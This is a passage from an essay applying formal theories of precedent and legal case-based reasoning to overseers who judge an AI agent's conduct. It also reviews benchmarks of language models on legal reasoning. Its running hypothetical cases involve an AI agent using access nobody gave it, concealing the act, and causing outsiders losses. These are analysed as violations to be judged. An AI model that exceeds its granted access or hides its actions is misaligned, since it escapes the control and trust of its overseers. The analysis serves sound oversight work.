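| 2: right to life | 22% | 15% |
| 3: prohibition of torture | 10% | 17% |
| 4: prohibition of slavery and forced labour | 71% | 39% |
| 10: freedom of expression | 2% | 20% |
| 11: freedom of assembly | 24% | −6% |

The negative figure is an estimation error. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges return to the facts where a clear legal test is hard to develop. The ban on torture has no exceptions, whereas the article on forced labour excludes military service, prison work and several other things. Their explanation is plausible, but there were too few cases per article for conclusive significance tests. The high figure for slavery, 71%, is a share of only 0.028 nats.

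Overall, the results modestly support reading the reasons. The network was small by today's standards and processed at most 512 tokens, or word fragments, from all the cited cases combined, so most of what the judges wrote was left out. The comparison may also favour the arguments because they name the articles in dispute, which the facts sections never do, so some of the extra information could simply be about which right the new case concerned. Text that helps predict a decision also may not be the part of the precedent that binds the court.

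### Can language models find the ratio?

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that finding the ratio is especially hard for AI because a ratio is an abstract legal concept, not a stretch of text. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the claim needs testing on current models, but most recent tests measure something easier or different.

Several studies use CaseHOLD, a collection of excerpts from US court opinions in which a court cites an earlier case and briefly summarises its holding. The test hides the summary, and the model must pick it from five similarly worded candidates. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) gave such questions to a range of models without examples or special training. On one question, about a doctrine that protects officially filed prices from challenge, the models chose three different answers. Amazon's Nova Pro justified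 its choice by how well the option fitted the surrounding text. This is a natural strategy because the model sees only the later court's discussion, not the decision whose holding it must identify.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) makes the task harder to pass by elimination. In one condition, it removes the correct holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions and adds the option "none of these". A model that always picks the most plausible holding will get all 1,670 wrong. The overseers also need a model that reads their files to be able to reject every candidate rule, because sometimes none of the rules it can think of will be the reason for their decision.

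*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,414 true-or-false questions built from whole Korean court judgments. Some questions ask whether a summary correctly preserves the facts, the legal sources and the reasoning that led to the holding. One of the most common problems was that models failed to notice when something legally essential was missing. This is a serious mistake when inferring prohibitions, because leaving out a condition usually makes the rule broader. If a summary of Case B left out the outsider's loss, the overseers would seem to have forbidden unauthorised access even where the affected person agreed and nobody else was harmed.

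Writing a good summary is harder than recognising one. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) comes closer to the overseers' task because it tested a model on writing the guiding principles of civil judgments from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, using only the court's reasons. The study drew on 5,081 cases, but its model had only about 7 billion parameters, so it is more useful for designing such a test than for judging what current models can do. A direct test would give a current model one full judgment, ask it to write the ratio, and have lawyers check which conditions the ratio includes and how general it is.

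## When past cases settle a new one

In Case A the overseers relied on the unauthorised access alone. Two formal models, the result model and the reason model, determine exactly whether this obliges them to condemn the next agent. The philosopher Horty (2025) gave both models their usual definitions and defends the reason model in his book *The Logic of Precedent*.

Three acts still need a decision. In Situation D, {v1, v2, v3, n3}, the agent did everything it did in Case A, and an outsider also lost money or data. Situation E, {v1, n3}, is the act the overseers are already considering. The agent did not hide it and fully undid it. In Situation F, {v1, v2, n2}, the agent used such access and concealed the act, but it prevented a worse harm.

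### The result model

Under the result model, a past violation settles a new case only if the new case supports finding a violation at least as strongly as the old one did. The new case must have every incriminating factor of the old case and no exculpating factor that the old case lacked.

In symbols, let X⁺ be the incriminating factors in a set of facts X, and let X⁻ be the exculpating ones. A violation with facts X forces a violation in a new case with facts Y if

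X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻,

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For a cleared case, the plus and minus signs change places.

Case A forces a violation in Situation D because D has both of A's incriminating factors, v1 and v2, and its only exculpating factor, n3, was already present in A. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*, meaning "with all the more reason", and Horty now prefers to call the result model the a fortiori model. Clearing the agent in D would require arguing either that Case A was wrongly decided or that an outsider's loss improved the agent's conduct.

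This model leaves Situation E open. E lacks the concealment in Case A and the outsider's loss in Case B, and either of those might have been decisive, so Cases A and B don't require the overseers to find wrongdoing. Case C doesn't require them to clear the agent either, because the affected person agreed in C but not in E.

The overseers' stated reasons do not affect whether past cases settle a new one. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, follows Horty in connecting the result model with Goodhart's theory of material facts. A court's explanation may help a reader identify those facts, but it adds no constraint of its own.

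### The reason model

In the reason model, a decision also ranks reasons. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same outcome. When the overseers find a violation on the basis of reason U, they rank U above every set of exculpating factors present in the case. They also rank every larger set of incriminating factors containing U above those sets, since adding an incriminating factor cannot weaken the case for a violation.

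In symbols, suppose the overseers found a violation on facts X for reason U. For any set of incriminating factors V and any set of exculpating factors W,

W < V if U ⊆ V and W ⊆ X⁻,

where W < V means that W has lower priority than V. A cleared case produces rankings in the same way, with the sides reversed. A new decision is permissible if the rankings it adds do not contradict any ranking already on record. An outcome is forced when every decision the other way would produce a contradiction.

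In Case A the overseers relied on {v1} although n3 was present, so they ranked {v1} above {n3}. They could clear the agent in Situation E only by relying on n3, the sole exculpating factor there. That would rank {n3} above {v1}, which contradicts the ranking from Case A, so they must find a violation. The same ranking settles Situation D, because {v1, v2, v3} contains v1 and therefore also outranks {n3}.

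The past cases do not settle Situation F. None of them involved an act that prevented a worse harm, so the overseers have never ranked n2 against anything. They may clear the agent because of n2 or condemn it because of v1, and either decision would add a ranking for later overseers to respect.

| Situation | Facts | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | v1, v2, v3, n3 | violation | violation |
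| E | v1, n3 | open | violation |
| F | v1, v2, n2 | open | open |

For a past violation to settle a new case, both models require that the new case contain no new exculpating factor. They differ only in which of the old incriminating factors the new case must contain. The result model requires all of them, whereas the reason model requires only those the overseers relied on.

Cleared cases, too, settle more new cases under the reason model than under the result model. In Case C the overseers ranked {n1}, the affected person's agreement, above {v1}. Suppose another agent uses access nobody gave it, with the affected person's agreement, but cannot undo what it did. The facts are {v1, n1}, so under the reason model the overseers must clear it. Under the result model they may condemn it, because the agent in C had also undone its act.

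Both models assume that a factor always favours the same side, but this is not always true. Undoing an act usually counts in an agent's favour, but an agent might also restore everything to destroy the evidence of an intrusion. If the overseers thought that had happened in Case A, they should not have recorded n3 as an exculpating factor there, and there would be no ranking to settle Situation E.

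### Whether the three cases agree

Contradictory precedents cannot constrain a new decision in this simple way, so the overseers should first check that Cases A, B and C are consistent. The main rankings are:

- Case A: {n3} < {v1}
- Case C: {v1} < {n1}
- Case B: {n1} < {v1, v3}

The past cases are consistent. Unauthorised access outweighs a complete repair, the affected person's agreement outweighs the access, and the access combined with a loss to an outsider outweighs the agreement.

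The agreement between B and C depends on the reason recorded in B. If the overseers had written that the access alone was enough, they would have ranked {v1} above {n1}, contradicting Case C, where they ranked {n1} above {v1}. This contradiction would not show in the facts and outcomes, because those are consistent under the result model whatever reasons the overseers gave.

Checking every pair of opposing reasons soon becomes impractical because the number of pairs doubles with each added factor. CATO's 26 factors would produce about 67 million pairs. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* describes a shortcut, which is to compare each case decided for one side with each case decided for the other and check whether each contains the reason that prevailed in the other. The 148 cases that CATO's builders analysed would need at most 5,476 comparisons. The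 overseers need only two comparisons, A with C and B with C. Case A does not contain C's reason, n1, and Case C does not contain all of B's reason, because no outsider lost anything in C.

Canavotto also proves that the reason model always leaves a decision-maker at least one permissible decision, even when the past cases conflict. For any new set of facts, the precedents force one outcome, force the other, or allow both. The overseers therefore never face contradictory duties, though they may often have to use their own judgment.

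### What the overseers have to record

The reason model settles Situation E only because the overseers wrote down why they condemned the agent in Case A. A bare list of violations omits those reasons, so the cautious approach is to assume that the overseers relied on every incriminating factor present. Under that assumption, the reason model forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model. Case A's reason becomes {v1, v2}, which leaves Situation E open again.

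Guessing a narrower reason is riskier. The facts and outcome of Case A fit {v1}, {v2} and {v1, v2} equally well, but only {v1} forces a finding of violation in E. If an analyst or a language model records {v1} as the reason when the overseers based their decision on the concealment, the record will bind them to a ranking they never adopted. The mistake is hard to notice because the conclusion in E follows correctly from the false entry.

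Even a true reason needs careful wording. Mullins points out that a reason with more factors constrains later courts less, because fewer new cases will contain all of them. An overseer in a hurry who writes only "unauthorised access" therefore decides more future cases than one who lists everything that seemed bad. Perhaps the shorter reason should decide fewer, since a short explanation is often a sign that the overseer thought less about other cases.

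The record also has to include the excuses that failed. If someone logged Case A as {v1, v2} with reason {v1}, leaving out the repair because it made no difference to the verdict, {v1} would not rank above {n3}, and Case A could no longer settle Situation E. Incident reports written to explain why an act was wrong may well leave out such facts. Someone also has to look for excuses in a new case before declaring the outcome forced. Until someone has asked whether the affected person agreed in Situation E, the overseers don't know that Case A settles it.

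### Case bases as classifiers

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) show how to treat a case base as a classifier with three outputs. For the overseers, these become "violation", "cleared" and a question mark for cases that the precedents don't settle. The case base is then a partial decision function, meaning that it gives a verdict for only some combinations of factors.

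If such a classifier outputs "violation" for some set of facts, it must still do so when someone adds incriminating factors or removes exculpating ones. The same condition applies to "cleared", with the two kinds of factor swapped. Liu and colleagues prove that a case base is consistent exactly when some classifier satisfies these conditions, covers every combination of factors and agrees with all the past cases.

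The result model requires the classifier to reproduce each case as it stands. The reason model instead requires it to reproduce a trimmed version that keeps the prevailing reason and all the opposing factors but drops the winning side's other factors. Trimming Case A removes the concealment and leaves {v1, n3} with the output "violation". Those are the facts of Situation E, so under the reason model the overseers have in effect already decided it.

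The six factors allow 64 combinations, including the one with no factors. The following totals show how many verdicts Cases A, B and C force.

| Model | Violation | Cleared | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| Reason model | 10 | 8 | 46 |

Recording reasons raises the number of settled combinations from 11 to 18 out of 64. Most combinations stay open, as expected with only three cases. Many of the 64 may never occur in practice, so these totals don't measure the share of real incidents that the precedents would settle.

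The classifier also provides a way to put the forced outcomes into words. Liu and colleagues show that a precedent's reason, together with the absence of every opposing factor that the precedent lacked, is always sufficient for its outcome. Applied to the three cases, this gives:

- From Case A: it is a violation to use access nobody has given, if the affected person has not agreed and the act prevents no worse harm.
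- From Case B: it is a violation to use such access and cause an outsider a loss, if the agent does not fully undo the act and it prevents no worse harm. The affected person's agreement makes no difference.
- From Case C: the agent is cleared if the affected person agreed, it concealed nothing and no outsider lost anything.

Together these statements cover all 18 settled combinations. The overseers have already committed themselves to this part of the prohibition, and any complete rule has to agree with it. Two rules that fitted all the outcomes of A, B and C now fail. "Forbid v1 when v2 or v3 is also present" would allow the act in Situation E. "Forbid v1 unless n1 and n3 are both present" would condemn the agent that had the affected person's agreement but could not undo its act.

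One rule that passes is "never use access that nobody has given you, unless the affected person has agreed and no outsider loses money or data". The same rule also passes with a further exception for acts that prevent a worse harm. The two versions give different answers for Situation F, so the overseers would have to choose between them using something other than precedent.

The method can also check automated decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) examines whether a machine-learning classifier's predictions of who will win, the plaintiff or the defendant, are consistent with the precedents, which ordinary training does not guarantee. If the overseers trained a classifier on their own decisions and it cleared the agent in Situation E, a check based on the reason model would flag the error, but one based on the result model would not. Neither check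 can detect a bad verdict when the precedents leave the case open.

### Horty's case for ranking reasons

The main alternative to both models is the view that a precedent lays down a rule. Alexander and Emily Sherwin have defended the strictest version, in which later courts must apply the rule unless they have the authority to overrule it. In a more popular version, which Horty calls the standard model, later courts can narrow the rule by adding exceptions.

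His example is a household where two parents, Jo and Jack, treat each other's decisions as precedents. Jo lets Emma stay up to watch television because she is nine, although she has not finished her dinner. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same permission. He has not finished his dinner either, and unlike Emma, he has not done his homework. If Jo set a strict rule that children aged nine and over may stay up, Jack has to say yes. Under the standard model, he may add an exception for unfinished homework.

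In the reason model, Jack doesn't need to rewrite anything. Jo ranked being at least nine above an unfinished dinner, so Jack can't use the unfinished dinner as a reason to refuse. But Emma had done her homework, so Jo never ranked age above unfinished homework, and Jack can refuse because of the homework.

Horty points out that if courts can change a rule to avoid a result they dislike, as the standard model allows, it is unclear how the rule binds them. The usual answer, due to Joseph Raz and A. W. B. Simpson, is that courts may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed version must still support the earlier decisions that relied on it. This does not explain why a court that believes it can improve a rule should observe those limits. Horty proves that a court working within them can reach exactly the decisions that the reason model permits. The limits therefore make sense as a way to respect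 the rankings that earlier courts established.

The two models permit the same decisions, so their outcomes cannot show which one is better. Horty prefers the reason model partly because it clearly separates distinguishing a precedent from overruling it. A court that distinguishes a precedent keeps the existing rankings and adds new ones, whereas a court that overrules it removes some. He also thinks the model better describes how judges reason. They weigh the considerations in a new case as anyone would, except where an earlier decision has already ranked one above another.

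Even that exception disappears under what Horty calls the natural model. A past decision is another fact about the world, and a court may give it whatever weight seems right. This gives each judge the most freedom to correct mistakes but makes decisions less predictable.

Horty also justifies the practice on the grounds that precedent lets members of a community with different values build a shared ranking of reasons without agreeing on a complete one in advance. An earlier article, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes this process as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances. Horty claims only that it is a sensible way to combine people's values, and that there may be others. One drawback is that the ranking depends partly on who hears which case first. If a lenient overseer had received Situation E before anyone decided Case A, they could have ranked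 {n3} above {v1}, and their decision would have bound the stricter overseers.

### What the defenders of other models reply

Those who think precedents set rules can reply that distinguishing a case always changes the rule, and that the reason model only hides the change. In Case A the overseers condemned an agent for using access nobody had given it, and in Case C they cleared an agent that had done the same thing. On this view, the decision in C changed or overruled the rule from A. If A's rule had stayed in force, it would also have settled Situation F, and the overseers would have to condemn the agent in F even though it prevented harm.

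Such a rule is easier for an agent's builders to follow, because they don't have to predict which new excuses the overseers will accept. The rule has some support in Schauer's view that judges in a system of precedent must overlook even some relevant differences. The reason model is partly consistent with that view. In Situation E, the overseers must ignore the absence of concealment, even though it could well be relevant, but they may still consider an excuse that nobody raised in the earlier case. This seems better for a new case base, since three decisions are too few to cover every good excuse.

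Defenders of the result model can point to how courts treat stated reasons. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, observed that a later court can re-examine an old case and confine the ruling to the facts of that case. Mullins gives an English example. An old doctrine protected employers from liability when one employee injured another, and the House of Lords avoided it by reinterpreting the precedents to cover only employees engaged in the same activity.

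The overseers could similarly announce that the real reason in Case A was {v1, v2}, although the file gives only {v1}. The ranking of {v1, v2} above {n3} would remain, so Situation D would still be a violation, but the ranking of {v1} above {n3} would disappear, so Situation E would be left open. Mullins proves that if courts may do this without restriction, and do it to every case, the reason model constrains them no more than the result model does.

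Horty answers that this amounts to overruling, because it removes a ranking that the earlier court established. Mullins largely agrees but calls it constrained overruling, since the facts and outcome of the old case remain in force. He suggests that it may be appropriate only for courts that can also overrule, and that it becomes harder to justify once later courts have applied the same reason to different facts. For example, if the overseers condemn the agent in Situation E because of {v1}, they can't later claim that this reason had always included concealment, because E involved none.

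According to Mullins, Lamond's version of the reason model binds later courts to the substance of a decision, not the earlier court's wording. Mullins himself concludes that the stated reason may be only an informal constraint, which makes some readings of a case much harder to defend but not impossible. The overseers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding now that anyone who wants to narrow a recorded reason must use the procedure for overruling a case.

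Both models may also miss some of a precedent's influence. In *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, Capps (2026) argues that to respect a precedent, a judge must treat its holding as true and adjust other beliefs to fit that assumption. This would explain why lawyers draw analogies to cases whose holdings do not apply. Capps develops the argument using Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how to revise degrees of belief in response to new information.

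On this approach, Case A might matter even in Situation F. If a complete repair does not excuse unauthorised access, then perhaps people's control over their own systems matters apart from any damage, and preventing a harm may be a weaker excuse than it first appears. The overseers could give this argument some weight and still clear the agent. This approach is less definite than one where past cases force an outcome, and two careful overseers might adjust their beliefs differently after reading the same case.

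## Distinguishing a new case from an old one

The three past cases do not settle Situation F, so the overseers may clear the agent because it prevented a worse harm (n2). If they do, they distinguish Situation F from Case A, in which they condemned an agent for using access that nobody had given it (v1).

### The two conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal conditions for distinguishing a precedent. The new ruling must keep all the factors in the old ratio and add at least one more, and it must still support the result the earlier court reached.

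A ruling in favour of the recipient who had pledged the trust property as security for a loan meets both conditions. It keeps the three old facts and adds her reliance on the property. The first recipient had not relied on it in that way, so she would still have to return it.

In Situation F, the overseers could clear an agent that used access nobody gave it (v1) if it prevented a worse harm (n2). The result in Case A would stand, because the agent there prevented nothing, but the rule from that case would change from "v1 is a violation" to "v1 is a violation, unless n2". Case C had already created an exception for the affected person's agreement (n1), so the full rule would be "v1 is a violation, unless n1 or n2".

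The conditions rule out some other ways of clearing an agent. In Situation D, the overseers cannot clear the agent on the grounds that it undid everything (n3). The agent in Case A also undid everything, so an exception for n3 would reverse the result in that case. They also cannot clear the agent in F by replacing Case A's rule with a rule against causing outsiders a loss, because that rule drops v1 and would forbid acts that have nothing to do with access.

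### Why narrowing a rule and ranking reasons agree

A court that narrows old rules under these conditions may reach exactly the decisions that the reason model permits. Horty established this equivalence in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*.

Suppose the overseers want to clear a new act because of W, a set of exculpating factors. They have to check each past violation, in which earlier overseers relied on some set of incriminating factors U. If the new act lacks any part of U, the old rule does not apply to it, and the old ranking does not stand in the way either. If the new act has all of U, they must narrow the old rule to "U, unless W". Whether they may do so depends on the facts of the old case:

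- If the old case lacked some part of W, the exception does not apply there, and the narrowed rule still condemns the old act. The earlier overseers never ranked U above W, so a decision that ranks W above U contradicts nothing.
- If the old case contained all of W, the exception would clear the old act, which the conditions forbid. The earlier overseers also ranked U above W when they condemned the act in spite of W, so the new decision would contradict their ranking.

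The two tests therefore always agree.

The argument assumes that the exception is the reason for the new decision. Read literally, the legal conditions would also let the overseers narrow A's rule to "v1 together with v2", which still condemns the agent in Case A but no longer covers Situation E. Horty counts this as overruling, as he does when a later court rewrites a recorded reason.

In his version, the overseers need a positive reason to clear the agent in E, and openness is not on their list of exculpating factors. If it were, they could distinguish E from A. Their freedom to distinguish cases therefore depends heavily on which factors they have agreed to recognise.

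### Whether any difference is enough

Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for doing the same. The parent denies being inconsistent, pointing out that one child has a missing tooth. Any two decisions can look consistent if the person making them may treat any difference as relevant.

Larry Alexander opposes distinguishing because he worries that if a judge who dislikes a precedent can always find some difference and turn it into an exception, the precedent does not constrain that judge. He and Emily Sherwin would abolish the practice. According to Stevens, they admit that their theory cannot account for distinguishing but consider this a minor drawback, because they think the alternative cannot show that precedents constrain anyone.

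This counts heavily against the proposal as a description of how courts work, since courts routinely distinguish cases. The proposal is more attractive as advice to a new institution, because a strict rule is easier to follow. But the overseers could then clear the agent in Situation F only by overruling Case A, because of a fact that nobody had in mind when deciding Case A.

Joseph Raz would let courts narrow a rule within the two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws on him for a further restriction, that a later court may make only the changes the earlier court would have made if it had faced the new facts. Schauer instead proposes a presumption against distinguishing. The entry objects that courts follow neither restriction, because they often draw distinctions without asking what the earlier court would have thought and do not usually treat distinguishing as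 needing special justification.

The overseers could still adopt either restriction for themselves. If the people who decided Case A are still available, their colleagues can ask them whether they would have cleared an agent that prevented a worse harm. A presumption would be easier to maintain once those people have left. Under it, anyone who wanted to rely on n2 would have to show that it was important as well as new.

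Grant Lamond, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks the rule view has a deeper problem. People make rules so that a whole class of cases gets the same treatment despite individual differences, and a general power to add exceptions defeats much of that purpose. It would also be odd if a junior court could rewrite the rules of the country's highest court, which it cannot overrule. Lawyers do not usually think of distinguishing a precedent as changing the law. They tend to say that the law was always subject to that distinction, although the earlier court never mentioned it.

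Lamond's own test is whether the new fact is a stronger reason against the old result than the old facts were. Suppose an overseer believes that the complete repair in Case A should have excused the agent. Another agent does the same thing at night. The time of day doesn't excuse the act, so the overseer must still find a violation. If the agent had also prevented a worse harm, the overseer could clear the agent.

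Alexander doubts that judges can make this kind of comparison. The overseer has to decide how much n2 adds to the case for clearing the agent, while pretending that the repair was not already enough. Horty's model avoids most of this difficulty because any exculpating factor that the old case lacked, however slight, lets the overseers decide either way. A difference in the time of day does not, because the time of day is not on the list of factors.

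This gives the overseers a workable answer to the problem of the missing tooth if they settle the list before they know which agent it will help. If an overseer can add a factor mid-case, the list offers little protection. A reasonable compromise is to allow new factors but require the overseers to say which side each one favours in all future cases.

McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, argues that Lamond and Raz disagree less than it seems. He says that Lamond describes Raz's theory inaccurately, and that the core of Lamond's theory is "extensionally equivalent" to Raz's, meaning that both allow the same decisions in the same cases. He adds that Lamond's theory needs several debatable assumptions that Raz's does not. The equivalence claim fits well with Horty's proof, which connects formal versions of the same two ideas. If McBride is right about the equivalence, the cases that courts have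 distinguished cannot settle the dispute.

The remaining disagreement is about how much justification a court owes when it distinguishes a precedent. Stevens reports Lamond's observation that judges distinguish a precedent as easily as they follow it, whereas changing an existing rule ought to require a stronger justification. A defender of rules might reply that the rule already contained the exceptions. Stevens doubts that anyone could write such a rule from a single case. It would be so long that reading it might take as much time as deciding the case without it.

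Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, adds that strict rule theorists' criticisms apply at least as much to their own theories. He thinks theories like those of Horty and Lamond answer these criticisms especially well, and they also explain distinguishing, which strict rule theories ignore.

Whether precedents bind depends partly on what counts as binding. For Schauer, a precedent binds if it can make a judge decide differently. Stevens thinks it is enough that the precedent changes the reasons a judge may consider, even if the verdict stays the same. Case A passes both tests in Situation E, at least under the reason model, because an overseer who would have cleared the agent for repairing everything now has to condemn it. Case A binds much more weakly in Situation F, where a single new factor leaves the overseers free to decide either way.

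Stevens recommends that judges compare the cases directly before they use that freedom. Looking for similarities helps a judge see the strongest argument for following the precedent and possible reasons for distinguishing it. The comparison does not limit what the judge may decide, but it is a sensible routine for overseers who might otherwise stop at the first difference they notice.

### Comparing cases issue by issue

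The problem gets worse as the list of factors grows. CATO's 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million possible cases. Bench-Capon argues that so many possibilities make it too easy to find a factor that distinguishes a new case, and that the reason model only partly solves this.

A single precedent covers few of the possible cases. CATO has 13 factors for each side, which allows about 67 million combinations. Suppose a plaintiff won a case that had two factors on each side. Under the result model, this precedent settles a new case only if the plaintiff has the same two factors, with or without others, and the defendant has no factor outside the original two. Only 8,192 combinations, or one in 8,192, meet those conditions. If the court relied on only one of the plaintiff's factors, the reason model doubles the number to 16,384. Many combinations would never occur in practice,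 so the precedent may settle a larger share of real disputes, but a lawyer who wants to distinguish it will usually find a difference.

Bench-Capon's solution is to compare cases one issue at a time, using CATO's hierarchy to sort the factors. In one of his examples, a company took security measures (F6) but disclosed information to outsiders (F10). A competitor then bribed an employee (F2) to get information it could have learned by reverse engineering (F16). The company wants to rely on *Mason*, in which the plaintiff won although others could easily have duplicated the recipe for Lynchburg Lemonade.

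Compared as a whole, the two cases are easy to distinguish, because the defendants in *Mason* broke a confidence and the new case involves a bribe. That difference matters only to whether the competitor behaved improperly, which nobody in this example disputes. It doesn't affect whether the information was valuable enough to protect. On that issue, the plaintiff's security measures count for protection in both cases and the ease of copying counts against it, so *Mason* supports the company.

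One remaining difference is that the plaintiff in *Mason* had a unique product (F15) and the company in the new case does not. Under the result model, the competitor could argue that the decision in *Mason* depended on the product's uniqueness. But the judges did not mention uniqueness when they dealt with this point, so the difference does not help the competitor under the reason model.

Far fewer precedents are needed when each issue is treated separately. No issue or sub-issue in Bench-Capon's scheme has more than five inputs, so at most 32 precedents would settle any one of them. Only three would settle whether the plaintiff protected the information it gave to outsiders. That question has two factors, and one of their four combinations is impossible because a plaintiff cannot restrict disclosures it never made. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole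 scheme, even under the result model. This number is realistic, since an earlier program for predicting trade secret cases used more than 180, but real disputes may not supply the particular combinations the scheme needs. The estimate also treats every factor as either present or absent.

Sorting factors into issues takes judgment, and the result can depend on it. Bench-Capon counts security measures as evidence both that the information was valuable and that the plaintiff kept it secret, because this matches the reasoning in *Mason*. If he had listed them only under secrecy, the plaintiff would have had no factor to counter reverse engineering on the issue of value.

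The overseers would face the same choice with six factors. Suppose they treated permission (v1 and n1) as one issue and harm (v3, n2 and n3) as another, and held that acting without permission is a violation whatever the harm. Preventing a worse harm would then be irrelevant to the permission issue, so the agent in Situation F would be found in violation. The overseers would have decided an open case by how they grouped the factors, perhaps without noticing. They should test any such scheme on invented cases before adopting it.

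### Telling significant differences from trivial ones

CATO's hierarchy also helps with differences that fall under the same issue, such as the difference between bribery and deception. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* turns arguments about such differences into exact rules.

Under these rules, a difference is a distinction only if it makes the new case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. Either a factor that helped the winner is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the loser appears only in the new case. Compared with Case A, Situation F has one distinction, the prevention of a worse harm (n2), and Situation E has one, the missing concealment (v2). Situation D has none, since the outsider's loss only makes the agent's conduct worse. The result model settles a new case exactly when it has no distinctions.

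The next step is to trace each distinction up the hierarchy to the broader concerns it supports. A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if, for at least one of those concerns, the other case has no supporting factor on the same side. An opponent can downplay it if the other case has a different factor that supports the same concern. A distinction is significant if a lawyer can emphasise it and an opponent cannot downplay it.

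Links in the hierarchy are either strong or weak. A factor weakly linked to a concern does not support that concern if the same case contains an opposing factor strongly linked to it.

In the study's worked example, a company sues a former employee for taking information that he knew was confidential. The company had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement. In the precedent, another company lost because it had no security measures. The waiver is new, but it favours the employee, so it is not a distinction. The employee's knowledge is a distinction. It supports the claim that he had notice that the information was confidential, and nothing in the precedent supported the company on that point. The company's lawyer can therefore emphasise this distinction, the employee's lawyer cannot downplay it, and it counts as significant. The company might still lose because it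 did so little to protect its information.

The method would give the overseers a finer test than the two legal conditions. Suppose they grouped preventing a worse harm (n2) and undoing the act (n3) under one concern, whether the agent left people worse off. Someone who wanted to condemn the agent in Situation F could then downplay n2, because the agent in Case A was condemned despite having a factor under the same concern. The legal conditions would still allow the overseers to clear the agent. A distinction's significance affects how convincing it is, and the overseers may reasonably disagree about whether preventing a harm and repairing one belong together.

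### How well language models find significant differences

The same study tested five models that reason before answering and one that does not. The models had three tasks, which were to list all the distinctions, judge the role of one distinction, and find all the significant ones. For the last two tasks, they also received the factor hierarchy as a text diagram. Each task had 253 items. For each item, one program drew four of CATO's factors for the new case and four for the precedent, and a solver program applied the rules to work out the correct answer.

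All six models listed the distinctions perfectly. The table gives their scores on the harder tasks. For comparison, the last column shows the chance that a model would judge four distinctions correctly in a row if each judgment were independent and as accurate as its judgments of single distinctions.

| Model | Judging one distinction | Finding all significant ones | Four correct judgments in a row |
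|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 30% | 0% | 1% |

Part of the fall comes from the scoring. A model got credit for finding the significant distinctions only if its list matched the solver's exactly, so a single mistake made the whole list wrong. With four distinctions, as in the pair of cases that the study discusses in detail, repeated small errors would explain nearly all of the fall for Qwen3 with reasoning, but much less of it for GPT-5. Each case has four factors, so a pair can have at most eight distinctions. Even eight independent judgments at GPT-5's accuracy would all be right 52% of the time, but GPT-5 got the full list right only 23% of the time.

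The remaining gap could be because GPT-5 loses track when it has to do everything at once, or because the items for the last task contained harder distinctions. GPT-5 may also have consistently read one of the definitions differently from the solver, in which case exact matching would repeatedly mark its answers wrong. Scores for each distinction would help to separate these explanations, but the study reports only whether the whole list was right.

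The scores for single distinctions are also hard to interpret. The paper says the task requires two yes-or-no answers, on whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and whether an opponent could downplay it, but the printed prompt contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. Guessing would score 25% if both answers were required and 50% if only one was, so the 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be well above chance or not much better than it.

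The cases were artificial, which probably made them harder in some ways. The generator was designed to produce items with opposing factors and competing paths through the hierarchy. In one item, gpt-oss-120b treated identical products (F18) as a significant distinction because it missed that a factor in the precedent, invasive techniques (F22), supported the same issue by another route. This was a mistake in reading a diagram. A lawyer with the facts of both cases might have seen the connection at once, or might have disagreed with the diagram. No lawyers did the tasks in the study, so there is no human score for comparison.

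One advantage of artificial cases is that a model cannot have read about them before. The study suggests that models may seem better at real cases because they can adapt analyses they have already seen. Its results therefore show how well these models applied unfamiliar rules, but are weaker evidence about whether a model would mishandle a real precedent.

The paper's title refers to its finding that models wrote longer reasoning when they got the answer wrong. On single distinctions, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The pattern is less consistent than the paper says, since Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens for right answers on both harder tasks. Difficult items probably cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so the finding does not show that longer reasoning hurts accuracy. Results for the two versions of Qwen3 suggest that reasoning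 helps, since the version that reasoned before answering scored 79% on single distinctions and the other scored 30%.

All six models date from 2025, and the much stronger models that have since replaced them may well do better. A program marks the answers, so the test would be easy to repeat. More recent research has mostly measured related skills. Zhang and Ashley found information about individual factors in the activations of small models, but they did not test whether a model can identify which differences matter. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tests how accurately models classify the way a later judgment treats an earlier one, a job for which legal publishers employ teams of editors. The overseers could use a model that did this well to find out whether somebody had already distinguished Case A, but they would still have to decide whether to do so again.

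The study's solver applies these rules automatically, so the overseers do not need a language model to do it. They would still have to draw the hierarchy themselves, which includes deciding whether n2 and n3 belong under the same concern.

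## Why rules learned from violations come out too broad or too narrow

Many records contain only violations. Disciplinary files and incident reports describe acts that someone judged wrong, and people seldom write up an act that turned out to be fine. Learning theorists call inferring a rule from such records "learning from positive examples". A positive example is a case that falls under the concept being learned. Here the concept is the prohibited act, so the positive examples are violations.

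If the overseers had never recorded Case C, they would know only that they condemned the agent in Cases A and B, and they might look for the rule in what the two cases share.

### What two violations have in common

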